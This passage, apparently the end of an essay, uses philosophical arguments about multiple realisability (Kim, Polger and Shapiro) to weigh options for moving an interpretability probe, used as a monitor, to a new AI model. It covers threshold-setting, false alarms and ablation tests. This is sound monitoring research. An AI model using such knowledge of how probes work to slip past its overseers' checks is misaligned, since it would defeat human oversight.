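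| The behavioural test | The functional role | Needs no particular realiser |

Kim's objection is strongest against reusing the probe unchanged and weakest against the behavioural test. Polger and Shapiro's doubts are a reason to start with the options that take less effort, since they may work.

Whichever it chooses, the company will need labelled examples from the new model to set the threshold and count false alarms. It should also ablate the direction in the new model to test whether the model uses the information, since it may contain the same information without using it.
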